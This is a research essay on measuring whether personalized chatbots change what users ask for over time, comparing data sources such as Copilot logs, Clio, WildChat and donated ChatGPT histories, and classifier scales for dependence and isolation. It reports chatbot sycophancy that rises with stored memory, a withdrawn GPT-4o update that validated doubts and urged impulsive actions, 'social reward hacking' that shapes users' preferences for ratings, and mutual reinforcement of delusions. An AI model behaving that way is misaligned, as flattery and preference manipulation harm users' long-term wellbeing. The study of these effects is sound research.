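# Measuring whether long use of personalized AI changes what people ask of it

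## What request drift is and what would count as evidence of it

Request drift is a lasting change, over weeks or longer, in what the same person asks a chatbot for. Much of it is probably harmless, since people find new uses for any tool and lose interest in old ones. The concern is mainly about personalized AI, meaning generative systems whose answers depend on stored information about the user, such as memory, past chats or custom instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have such features. A system that adapts to someone for months may also change that person, and they may come to ask for things they would not otherwise have asked for.

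Three kinds of drift cause concern. Requests can become more extreme in content. They can become more dependent, as the user relies on the system for decisions or emotional support, or more isolating, as the user turns to it in place of other people. These changes often occur together, but they don't have to. Someone can depend on a chatbot to pick their pension fund without seeing friends any less.

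Take an invented user, Irene, a self-employed bookkeeper who starts using a chatbot in January.

| Month | Typical new request | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| January | Spreadsheet formulas, polite payment reminders | Irene leaves the memory feature on |
| February | Wording for a message to her sister after a quarrel | A free plan brings in millions of new users |
| March | Whether her sister has treated her unfairly | Irene's partner moves out |
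| April | A decision on whether to attend a family lunch | The company replaces the default model |
| May | Company most evenings, at the hour when she used to ring a friend | Two colleagues mention that they confide in chatbots too |
| June | A message to her sister, written to hurt; also knee exercises and a tax question | The company changes the software that labels conversations |

Irene's April request is dependent. Her evening chats in May are also isolating, because they replace phone calls, and her June message is extreme. Drift has to last, so one bad evening would not count. It also has to be a within-person change, measured by comparing Irene's later requests with her own earlier ones rather than with somebody else's.

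### How personalization could produce drift

The proposed mechanism is a loop in which a request shapes what the system stores, the stored memory shapes the next answer, and the answer shapes the next request. The evidence is good for the first step, fair for the second and thin for the third.

The chatbot can remember Irene's quarrel without her telling it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated histories of ChatGPT users. The system created 96% of them without an explicit instruction such as "remember" or "note that". (The researchers searched for trigger words, so they will have missed some instructions phrased differently.) About half the entries, 52%, held psychological information such as a goal, a belief or a fear. Most were faithful to what the user had written, so the loop can occur even when the system's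 notes are accurate, such as a note that Irene feels exploited by her sister.

The second step involves sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models a memory profile drawn from each student's chats and asked the models for personal advice. Compared with answers given without context, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect varies by model.

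In a later test at Meta, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure, counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversation from a different persona also raised it, which suggests that part of the effect has little to do with tailoring. Because each model gave a single reply to a scripted message from a synthetic persona, the test can show how a profile changes an answer but not how months of such answers affect a person.

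For the third step, from answer to next request, researchers have mostly studied delusions, a severe case of the extreme direction. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reported 300 simulations in which the user's and the chatbot's paranoia reinforced each other, but the users were simulated too. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from the real chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the person's and the chatbot's messages could each influence the other's later ones fitted much better than a model without the chatbot's influence on the person. The chatbot's influence on the person was weaker at first than the person's on the chatbot, but it faded more slowly.

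A loop would produce that pattern, but so could a third factor that affected both sides, such as a worsening illness. Mehta and colleagues accept that order in time is necessary but not sufficient for causation. In addition, many of their participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and the model tracks influence from one message to the next, whereas drift takes weeks.

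### Flattery and short-term approval

Training could strengthen the loop. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards (longer conversations, more disclosure, better ratings) but harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a user who has become easier to please gives better ratings. Standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that when preferences can change, these methods come close to rewarding a system for changing them.

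The best-known case dates from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Trials with a small number of users had gone well before release, but this is limited reassurance because users tend to give high ratings to chats that researchers judge potentially disempowering.

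However, people don't reward flattery consistently enough to assume that models trained on their judgments will learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three large collections of human judgments between pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though in all three collections the two answers were most often tied on agreeableness. The margins were often widest where agreement was warranted. But the collections differed on mistaken claims about morals or other people, a category that might roughly include Irene's complaints about her sister. For these claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which was built to capture diverse values across five countries. How much training rewards flattery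 seems to depend a good deal on whose approval the company collects and how.

### Rival explanations for a rise

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found a rise in companionship requests in the donated histories of 300 ChatGPT users. The share of participants who treated the chatbot as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Personalization may have contributed to this rise, but there are at least six other possible causes.

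People's requests can change for reasons unrelated to the AI. Irene's partner left in March, and she might have wanted company in the evenings whatever software she used. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Emotional cues became more frequent in a small group's conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to the model's behaviour or to events in those users' lives. Delusions might likewise have run the same course whatever the chatbot replied. Radio and television supplied the content of many delusions without necessarily causing them.

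The user base also changes, which can produce a composition effect. If 5% of a service's established users ask for companionship and 15% of newcomers do, the overall share doubles to 10% once newcomers make up half of all users, even though no individual has changed. A fixed panel of 300 donors is less exposed to this effect, but it can still be affected if some donors started later than others.

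Sending more messages can also look like drift. If a steady 2% of someone's messages are companion-like, and each message is independent of the rest, they have a 33% chance of sending at least one such message in a month when they send 20. At 60 a month, the chance is 70%. More chatting alone could therefore produce a rise like the one Karnam and colleagues found. It cannot fully explain their results, however, because the average share of companion-like turns also rose, from 5.7% to 9.1%.

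A change in the model could also explain the rise. The rise began with the release of GPT-4o, which made spoken conversation more natural, and participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken turns, compared with 14% of other turns. The chatbot's human-like language roughly doubled over the period, while the participants' stayed between 20% and 30% of turns. If the new model in April leads Irene to make more personal requests, her requests have drifted, but her six months with a personalized system did not cause the change.

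People may also have become more open about things they already wanted. Irene may have wanted company in January but thought it an odd thing to type, so her first request for it appeared in the log only later. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that participants in a five-day trial came to regard sharing intimate information with AI as more acceptable, and that personalization made no significant difference to this.

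Finally, the labeller may have changed. Researchers rarely read every conversation. They use a classifier, usually a language model, to mark whether a message or conversation shows a given feature. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose labels for the user's relationship to the chatbot were accurate 72% of the time in a hand-checked sample. Because GPT-4o read whole conversations, a warmer reply from a newer chatbot could change how it labelled the user's own words. A company that switches classifiers may see a jump that users didn't cause. Labels may also shift when the product name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that chatbots' scores for identical items changed over days and weeks, although less than they differed between chatbots. Those scores were political judgments by systems with web access, and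 labels on old conversations may well be steadier.

### Harmless learning and broader use

Irene's knee exercises and tax question are also drift, but they are no cause for concern. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes growing activity among existing users to better models and to the discovery of new uses. Karnam and colleagues found that participants' topics became more varied and read this as a possible sign of growing reliance. It may be, but people's topics also become more varied as they learn to use a general-purpose tool.

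Not all users broaden their requests over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared the first and last quarters of individual users' histories. Users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot narrowed their range of purposes and subjects by roughly 10–30%, while less active users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, widened theirs. Small talk, the category closest to companionship, fell very slightly among the most active Copilot users and among both the least and the most active WildChat users, though it was already rare.

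Drift should therefore be judged by what a person asks the chatbot to do, rather than by the range of their requests. Asking for knee exercises is learning, but if Irene asks the chatbot to settle whether she needs a doctor every time something hurts, she is handing over a decision.

### Requests and outcomes

Logs record what Irene types, but researchers have to ask her about outcomes, such as whether she is lonely, sees fewer friends or regrets the message to her sister. Phang and colleagues measured the two separately, using classifiers for conversations and questionnaires for loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use.

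It is risky to infer from people's requests either that they are lonely or that they are not. In the data from Karnam and colleagues, the most common topic of companion-like conversation was roleplay, at 43%, followed by mental health at 24%. Some of the roleplay users may have been lonely, and others were presumably enjoying a story. A lonely person who asks only for help with code leaves no sign of loneliness in the log. A rise in isolating requests therefore does not by itself show that people have become isolated, though panel surveys can measure loneliness directly.

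### The causal question

What would this person have asked for without the system, or with a less personalized one?

Suppose 2% of Irene's requests were dependent in January and 14% in June, but the June figure would have been 11% if she had lived through the same six months with memory switched off. Personalization then accounts for 3 points of the 12-point rise, and everything else, including her partner's departure and the new model, accounts for the other 9. The effect of personalization is the difference between the two June figures, only one of which can be observed.

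The idea comes from earlier work on recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) called using a person's starting preferences as the baseline "very crude", because people change anyway. They proposed comparing against "natural preference shifts", how preferences would have changed without the system's influence, and approximated these with a recommender that chose items at random. They tested the method only in simulation. A chatbot that answered at random would be useless, so the practical substitute is the same chatbot without memory.

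The two halves of the question need different data. Without a chatbot, Irene might have asked a friend, a search engine or nobody, so there would be no chatbot requests to count. Measuring the effect of having a chatbot at all therefore requires data on outcomes or on where else she took her questions. Measuring the effect of personalization can use requests, because people make them to both the more and less personalized versions. The cleanest method is a holdout, a randomly chosen group kept without a feature such as memory.

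The trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes close to a test of request drift. They randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier sessions, or one with a profile from a survey, and each person discussed relationships with it once a day. Perceived closeness to the chatbot grew at much the same pace in all three groups. Personal disclosures, counted from the messages, rose by about 0.16 per session without personalization and 0.25 with summaries of earlier sessions, but participants' own reports of how much they disclosed did not differ. The result for counted disclosures was exploratory and was not corrected for the study's many comparisons. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial did not test what would have happened without one. The researchers also set each day's topic, so participants could choose how much to reveal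 but had much less choice in what to ask for.

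## Choosing the records: company logs, public chat collections and donated histories

To see drift in Irene's requests, a researcher has to know that the January spreadsheet questions and the June message to her sister came from the same person. The records should start with her first conversation, because a log that began in April would make asking a chatbot to decide about a family lunch look like her normal behaviour. Somebody must have kept them for the full six months. They should include her actual messages, since a topic label such as "family" would fit both the February request for wording and the April request for a decision. Being watched should also not have changed what she typed.

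No source does well on all five counts. Chatbot companies' logs come closest, but outsiders can rarely use them. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call this lack of access a large bottleneck for research on long-run effects. Outsiders mostly depend on public chat collections or histories that users donate.

### Company logs that follow the same users

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had access to Bing Copilot logs from inside Microsoft. Their paper, *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, started with every conversation held in the English-language interface between 1 January and 30 September 2024. Account logins and cookies linked conversations to users, but the logs didn't mark a user's first conversation, so they dropped everyone who appeared before 1 April and treated the remaining users as new.

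The rule is probably right for most people, but it would wrongly count someone as new if they last used Copilot in December and came back in April, or if they had no account and had cleared their cookies. It also uses up a third of the data, leaving at most six months to observe any change, so a user whose requests shifted in their eighth month would look stable.

Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few users with enough history to study. Hicke and Tomlinson instead drew about 250 users for each number of active days from one to 49, plus a group active on 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They drew a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to represent the user base as a whole.

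This design gives heavy users far more weight than their share of the user population, so an average over all 11,905 users does not describe a typical user. It also ties activity to starting date, because anyone with 50 active days by 30 September must have started by 12 August, whereas a one-day user could have started at any time. Some of the difference between heavy and light users may therefore come from when they joined, since early and late joiners did behave differently.

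Copilot in 2024 was also an unlikely place to find dependence or isolation, because about 62% of conversations at the start of the period were simple factual lookups.

### Why Clio cannot follow a person

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) designed it so that nobody has to read the conversations. A language model first notes a few features of each chat, such as its topic, under instructions to leave out private details. Irene's April chat might become "user asks whether to attend a family event". Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Another model checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information. Analysts see the titles, summaries and totals.

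Clio recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time in a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, and an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. But Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free-text summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about ways to extract private information from this kind of output.

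Clio can show that many people ask Claude about family quarrels in a given week, but not whether a particular person asks about them more than she used to. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, research runs never examine an individual's behaviour. The obstacle to following one person is mainly a defensible privacy policy rather than a technical limit, since the company also runs a separate version for safety work, whose results a small number of authorized staff can trace back to accounts.

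Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, worked within this policy when they looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They classified 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025, each in isolation. A classifier applied this way to Irene's June chat could detect that she was handing over a decision, and even that she became more insistent as the chat went on, but it would have no January chat for comparison.

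A second problem is that Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time. To look back over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps for longer. These showed a rise, but its cause is uncertain because people choose which chats to rate, and the kind of person who rates them may change from month to month.

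A company could partly work around the ban on linking chats by labelling each one with the time since the user's first conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson cite an Anthropic report that compared users by days since sign-up. Such a comparison shows how long-standing users differ from newcomers, but not how the long-standing users behaved when they were new.

### WildChat

WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a website in exchange for permission to share their conversations. Anyone can download the text, which makes WildChat valuable for testing classifiers, but it is much weaker as a record of individuals.

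The largest release, WildChat-4.8M, identifies people only by country, state and a hash (a scrambled code) of their internet address. One person who uses a phone and a home computer can therefore appear as two users, and a household can appear as one. If Irene and her partner had both used WildChat from their flat, the mix of requests from that address would have changed when the partner moved out in March, even if neither had asked for anything new.

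Very few addresses have enough conversations to track change over time. Karnam and colleagues counted 2.6 million addresses and found that about 95% had a single conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

It is also hard to tell which of the busiest addresses belong to individuals. To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses, but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The cut was reasonable, though it would also have removed anyone who had chatted with the system most days for a year. It probably removed most of the 837 long-term addresses.

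Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of WildChat-4.8M consisted of prompts built on repeated templates, which suggests that they were sent by programs and weren't part of real conversations. The most common template, with about 200,000 copies, was an instruction to play a named character chatting playfully in a gaming group. A classifier for companionship could easily count these prompts as lonely people seeking company. Templated prompts surged after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only earlier data. A study that didn't account for the surge might report it as a dramatic change in what people ask of AI.

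WildChat's users are unusual too. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with Copilot's users on a measure where 0 means identical. WildChat was closer to heavy Copilot users than to light ones, both in the mix of purposes (0.26 versus 0.34) and in subject matter (0.19 versus 0.28). Even WildChat's light users asked about programming nearly three times as often as Copilot's light users did.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people hand personal judgments to chatbots, used a version of the release that excludes the 1.5 million conversations flagged as toxic. Excluding them is sensible for many purposes, but it removes much of what a study of extreme requests would need to count.

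### Donated histories

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues used this right to build InVivoGPT, the collection behind their findings on companionship. They recruited 300 donors through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each donor requested their data from OpenAI and uploaded it to the researchers' site, earning $5 for the conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and optional files. The collection contains 138,000 conversations with 825,000 exchanges, dated from December 2022 to January 2026. About half the donors lived in the United States, so the method evidently works outside Europe too.

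Donated histories are the best material outside the companies for measuring drift. An account identifies a user far better than an internet address does, and the average donor's activity spanned 714 days. Each message is labeled with its time and the model that answered, which helps when a company changes models. Dash and colleagues could also use the histories to see when ChatGPT updated its memory, so the record covers some of the personalization as well as the requests.

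Donated histories can still be incomplete. An export presumably lacks any chats the donor deleted beforehand, and those may be the most embarrassing or extreme. If Irene had moved her evening chats to another provider's product in May, it would look from her ChatGPT history as if she had stopped wanting company.

The entry rule has a larger effect. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to ensure there was enough to compare. But the rule applied when they donated, so it selected people partly by what happened after they started using ChatGPT. It excluded people who got bored after a month, as well as those who began to rely on it, became alarmed and quit before qualifying. People who kept finding new uses were more likely to reach 100 conversations, so the sample probably shows more growth in use than a group of newcomers followed from their first day would. Within-person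 comparisons remain valid for the donors, but they can't be extended to everyone who signs up.

Many people who could donate do not. Of the 932 people who began the survey by Cheng and colleagues, 139 were eligible (regular personal use and more than 50 past conversations), and 52 of those finished. More people drop out when researchers ask for data again. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 participants completed the whole study and donated their ChatGPT histories. A follow-up obtained data from 425 of the 767.

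Donors also differ from people who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, 237 participants donated chat logs. People were more likely to donate if they were single, had used the service for longer or disclosed more to it, and less likely if they had higher well-being or used it more intensely. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's likelihood of donating and corrects the results accordingly. The model cannot correct for reasons to refuse that nobody measured, such as shame about a particular conversation.

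### The observer effect

People may behave differently when they know someone is recording them. WildChat's users agreed in advance to share their conversations, which is partly why Karnam and colleagues consider the collection poorly suited to studying natural change. The same concern applies to trials. Copilot's users were not reacting to a particular study, although some people are no doubt careful about what they tell any company.

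Caution that wears off is a bigger problem for a study of drift than constant caution. As participants forget about the recording, they may type more personal things, and the log would show a rise that the study itself caused. If Irene held back equally in January and June, comparing the two months would still reveal most of the change.

Donated histories largely avoid this, because the donors had written their messages before anyone asked for them. However, this may be true only of a first donation. Cheng and colleagues showed each participant an analysis of their own chats, and many were surprised and dissatisfied, and said they meant to change how they used AI. A second donation from the same people would partly reflect the effect of seeing that analysis.

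### Consent, thresholds and what to store

Consent is difficult when a study runs for months. Irene might agree in January to share her chats without knowing what she will type in June. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which researchers ask participants again as the study goes on. People who donate their chat histories agree after they have written the chats, though few will reread several hundred conversations first. Many of Irene's chats also mention her sister, who hasn't agreed to share anything. The Copilot study relied on Microsoft's privacy statement and an internal ethics review.

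Letting donors edit their histories gives them more control but can distort the measurement. Participants in the Character.AI study could use a browser tool to remove sensitive passages before uploading. They had good reason to want this, but the passages people remove are likely to include the requests researchers want to track.

Privacy thresholds have a similar drawback. Hicke and Tomlinson published only figures that combined data from more than 200 users, about 1.7% of their 11,905. If 1% of those users had become steadily more dependent on Copilot, the study could not have reported on them as a group. Clio's minimum group sizes likewise make it a poor tool for finding rare behaviour, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

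Researchers must also decide whether to keep the text of the chats or only the labels. Cheng and colleagues stored no conversations, only labels, timestamps and totals. Their tool sent each participant's chats to Google's Gemini for classification, then produced a file that the participant could inspect before deciding whether to share it. This probably reassures donors, although another AI company still processes their chats. Karnam and colleagues kept the text. They labelled it with GPT-4o because OpenAI had already received the chats.

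Keeping only labels becomes a problem if someone later finds a fault in the classifier or wants to ask a new question. The file from Cheng and colleagues records whether Irene asked for a decision, but not whether she asked the chatbot because she had stopped ringing a friend. To find out, the researchers would need her to upload everything again. If they had stored the text, they could also run one fixed classifier over the whole period instead of switching labellers partway through. Karnam and colleagues can do this only for a limited time, because they have promised to delete the data within three years of finishing the research.

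For studying drift, keeping the text for a limited time under tight security seems worth the extra risk if donors understand that risk. Researchers should also keep a way to contact donors. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analyzed the full histories of 36 undergraduates but kept no link between a history and its donor. This protected the students well but prevented anyone from later asking a particular student whether they had become lonelier.

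The sources suit different questions:

| Question | Bing Copilot logs | Claude chats through Clio | WildChat | InVivoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common is a type of request among a product's users? | Yes, from the daily samples | Yes, for the period sampled | No, its users are unusual | No, it has only long-term users |
| Do the same people's requests change? | Yes, over six months at most | No | Only roughly, for a few hundred addresses | Yes, over about two years on average |
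| What do people ask for when they first arrive? | Yes, with some returning users mixed in | Only with sign-up dates attached | No | Only for people who stayed |
| Have users become lonelier? | No | No | No | Only with repeated questionnaires |
| Can outside researchers relabel the text? | No | No | Yes | No |

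## Scoring requests for extremity, dependence and isolation

A researcher who has all of Irene's messages from January to June still has to define what the classifier should detect. Three published sets of definitions are detailed enough to compare. OpenAI defines emotional cues, Anthropic defines levels of severity, and Karnam and colleagues define the roles a user gives the chatbot. None of the three sets covers all three directions of drift.

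### OpenAI's emotional cues

Phang and colleagues built a set of 25 classifiers called EmoClassifiersV1. Suppose Irene types one evening in May, "Nobody else is up. Can we just talk for a bit?" The system would score her chat like this:

1. A language classifier checks that the conversation is in English and drops it if it isn't.
2. Five broad classifiers read the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence.
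3. Twenty narrower classifiers wait for the result. Each belongs to one or more of the broad ones and runs only if at least one of those has fired. Otherwise the system records a "no" for it.
4. The narrower classifiers that do run go through the chat message by message. Twelve judge the user's messages (is she seeking support?), six judge the assistant's (does it use a pet name?) and two judge a message and its reply together.
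5. If any message gets a "yes", the whole conversation counts as a "yes" for that classifier.
6. The user's score is the share of her conversations that count. If Irene has 40 conversations in May and 6 of them count as seeking support, she scores 15%.

For ordinary ChatGPT traffic the researchers used a variant of step 4 that judged the whole conversation in a single query.

Step 3 saves a lot of computing. The study ran about 36 million classifications on 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25. But the step also causes the system to miss some requests. "Potential dependence" here means relying on the chatbot for emotional validation or support. If Irene asked calmly in April whether to attend the family lunch, probably none of the five broad classifiers would flag it, and the system would record a "no" for all twenty narrower ones. It would also miss someone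 who lets a chatbot pick their pension fund.

The design's best feature for studying drift is its separate scoring of the user and the chatbot. In a trial, Phang and colleagues assigned some people a chatbot with an engaging voice and others one with a neutral voice. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues from the chatbot, but not consistently more from the users. A combined score would have shown conversations becoming more emotional, but not that the change came mostly from the chatbot.

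The final percentage depends on everything else the person uses the AI for. If Irene still has 6 support-seeking conversations in June but adds 60 about her tax return, her score falls from 15% to 6%. If she keeps one conversation open all month, her score can only be 0% or 100%. Researchers should report the number of support-seeking conversations, and ideally the number of support-seeking messages, along with the percentage.

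### Anthropic's severity scales

A yes-or-no label treats a passing remark and a desperate plea alike. Sharma and colleagues used four levels instead, and three of their scales bear on dependence and isolation:

| Level | Reliance | Attachment | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is one tool among many | The user sticks to the task | The user is stable and has support |
| Mild | The user checks with it habitually but copes without it | Chats are a pleasant routine | The user is stressed but coping |
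| Moderate | The user struggles without it and takes most problems to it | The user prefers it to people for emotional needs | The user is in acute distress or major upheaval |
| Severe | The user cannot function without it | The user's identity is bound up with it | The user is in crisis or danger |

The instructions for the reliance scale tell the classifier to focus on what happens when the AI is unavailable. Long conversations, frequent sessions and questions about many parts of life do not count as evidence of dependence by themselves. This sensibly avoids treating every heavy user as dependent, but it means that users have to put their dependence into words. Some of the scale's examples describe people who return three times in a day or keep coming back for months, but the classifier receives one conversation at a time and can detect this only if the user mentions it. A study with linked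 logs could count the returns.

Irene's April request would fall under a separate scale for "action distortion potential", which rates how far users hand over decisions that involve their values. Several of Anthropic's scales therefore cover parts of what this section counts as dependence. Isolation is also split across scales. Reliance covers the loss of human support, attachment covers a preference for the AI, and vulnerability covers isolation as a source of distress.

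The scales are least useful for measuring extremity. The closest one, "reality distortion potential", mainly measures whether the AI's replies mislead the user. An initial screening step also removes conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues did not think an AI should empower people to pursue harmful aims. This exclusion makes sense in a study of disempowerment, but Irene's June message, which she wrote to hurt her sister, might never be scored because of it.

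### Adviser, assistant or companion

Karnam and colleagues used a simpler measure, classifying each exchange by the role the user gives ChatGPT. An adviser has higher standing than the user and offers expertise, an assistant takes instructions, and a companion is more of an equal. Participants treated ChatGPT as an adviser in 47.6% of exchanges, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%.

Labelling each exchange can reveal a role change within a conversation, such as when Irene starts with an invoice and ends up asking for company. But the roles are a poor measure of severity. "What should I consider before deciding?" and "Decide for me" could both put the chatbot in the adviser role. Similarly, the companion role covers both a chat that replaces a phone call to a friend and one that replaces an hour of television.

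### A scale for each direction

The scales below use Anthropic's four levels but apply them only to what the user asks for. They are a proposal, and nobody has validated them.

| Level | Extreme | Dependent | Isolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Tell my sister I can't come on Sunday." | "What should I consider before deciding about the lunch?" | "Help me plan what to say when I ring my friend." |
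| 1 | "Word it so she feels a bit guilty." | "Would you go if you were me?" | "Keep me company for a bit." |
| 2 | "Write something about her divorce that will really hurt." | "Decide for me whether I go." | "I'd usually ring my friend about this, but I'd rather talk to you." |
| 3 | "Help me frighten her into leaving town." | "I can't decide anything without you. Tell me what to do today." | "Tell my friends I won't be seeing them any more. I only need you." |

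The extremity scale would need different examples for each subject, since there is no obvious way to match degrees of cruelty to a relative with degrees of belief in a conspiracy. It should also exclude fiction, as EmoClassifiersV1 does, so that a crime novelist's requests aren't scored as extreme. For dependence, the labeller should record whether the person wants a decision or comfort, because requests for one can rise while requests for the other fall.

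The levels are unevenly spaced. Three people moving from 0 to 1 would raise the average as much as one person moving from 0 to 3, although the second change is much more worrying. Reporting the share and number of requests at level 2 or above is safer.

Isolation has the weakest validated measures. EmoClassifiersV1 has a label for users who say they prefer the chatbot to people for emotional conversations, and another for using it to relieve loneliness, but neither establishes that the user has given up any human contact. The other two systems have no separate isolation label. These studies also cover extremity poorly, but a reader can usually judge it from the request itself, while the fact needed to judge isolation is often missing from the text. Irene's evening chats in May replace calls to a friend, but the chats would score 1 at most unless she mentions the friend.

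### What counts as dependence

Psychologists disagree about whether bonds with chatbots amount to attachment or addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, which concluded that the evidence does not establish either. In classic attachment theory, people stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not by itself count as problematic use.

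The review shows that the evidence is weak, but it doesn't rule out that some people are attached or addicted. Its set of studies is also not exhaustive, and the team had to go back and verify its sources because the logs of the original database search were lost.

Other researchers use the clinical terms more readily. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework, citing emerging clinical observations of vulnerable people who became unwell. Their paper is a viewpoint article and does not test the idea. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) argues that some applications, including the companion app Replika, can evoke attachment behaviours similar to those between people. This is compatible with much of what Impram and Szabo's team concluded, since someone can show some attachment behaviours without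 the bond serving all four functions.

Existing questionnaires do not resolve the dispute. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), many studies use an addiction framework although addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found that researchers either adapt scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction or write their own, and that some of the new scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. The trial by Phang and colleagues instead measured emotional dependence with an existing scale whose criteria include intense longing for a partner.

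Newer questionnaires are specific to AI. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (2026) describes the Dependence on Artificial Intelligence scale for undergraduates, which covers emotional reliance and maladaptive use. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) treated dependence as separate from daily use and warned that a high score does not automatically mean addiction or harm.

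Researchers can measure drift in Irene's requests without diagnosing her. They can record that she asked the chatbot to make a decision, or turned to it when upset. Her log might also show distress after an outage, but the log is poor evidence of whether chatting has crowded out the rest of her life, which is central to any claim of addiction.

### Checking labels against human judgment

Karnam and colleagues tested GPT-4o's labels on 50 conversations containing 262 exchanges. Two of the researchers labelled them by hand, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 76.8% across six kinds of label, from 70% for topics to 83% for human-like language from the chatbot.

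The researchers' comparison of GPT-4o with humans is too generous to GPT-4o. They noted that average agreement between the humans, at 83.8%, was not much higher than GPT-4o's accuracy, so people found the task almost as hard. But the human figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, and accuracy does not. For the adviser, assistant and companion roles, kappa was 78%. If the roles were about as common in the test sample as in the full collection, the two humans gave the same label in roughly 87% of exchanges, while GPT-4o was right in 72%.

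A model can apply a definition accurately even when the definition captures the wrong thing. Karnam and colleagues counted a user as treating ChatGPT like a human if the message contained cues such as "you" or "please". GPT-4o applied this definition with 82% accuracy, and about 72% of the messages it flagged contained a second-person pronoun. But the definition would include "Could you fix this formula, please?", and many people simply type that way.

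For the Anthropic scales, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included extra severe cases, which was a good way to test the upper levels, but the results cannot be used to estimate how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. A separate check found that the screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

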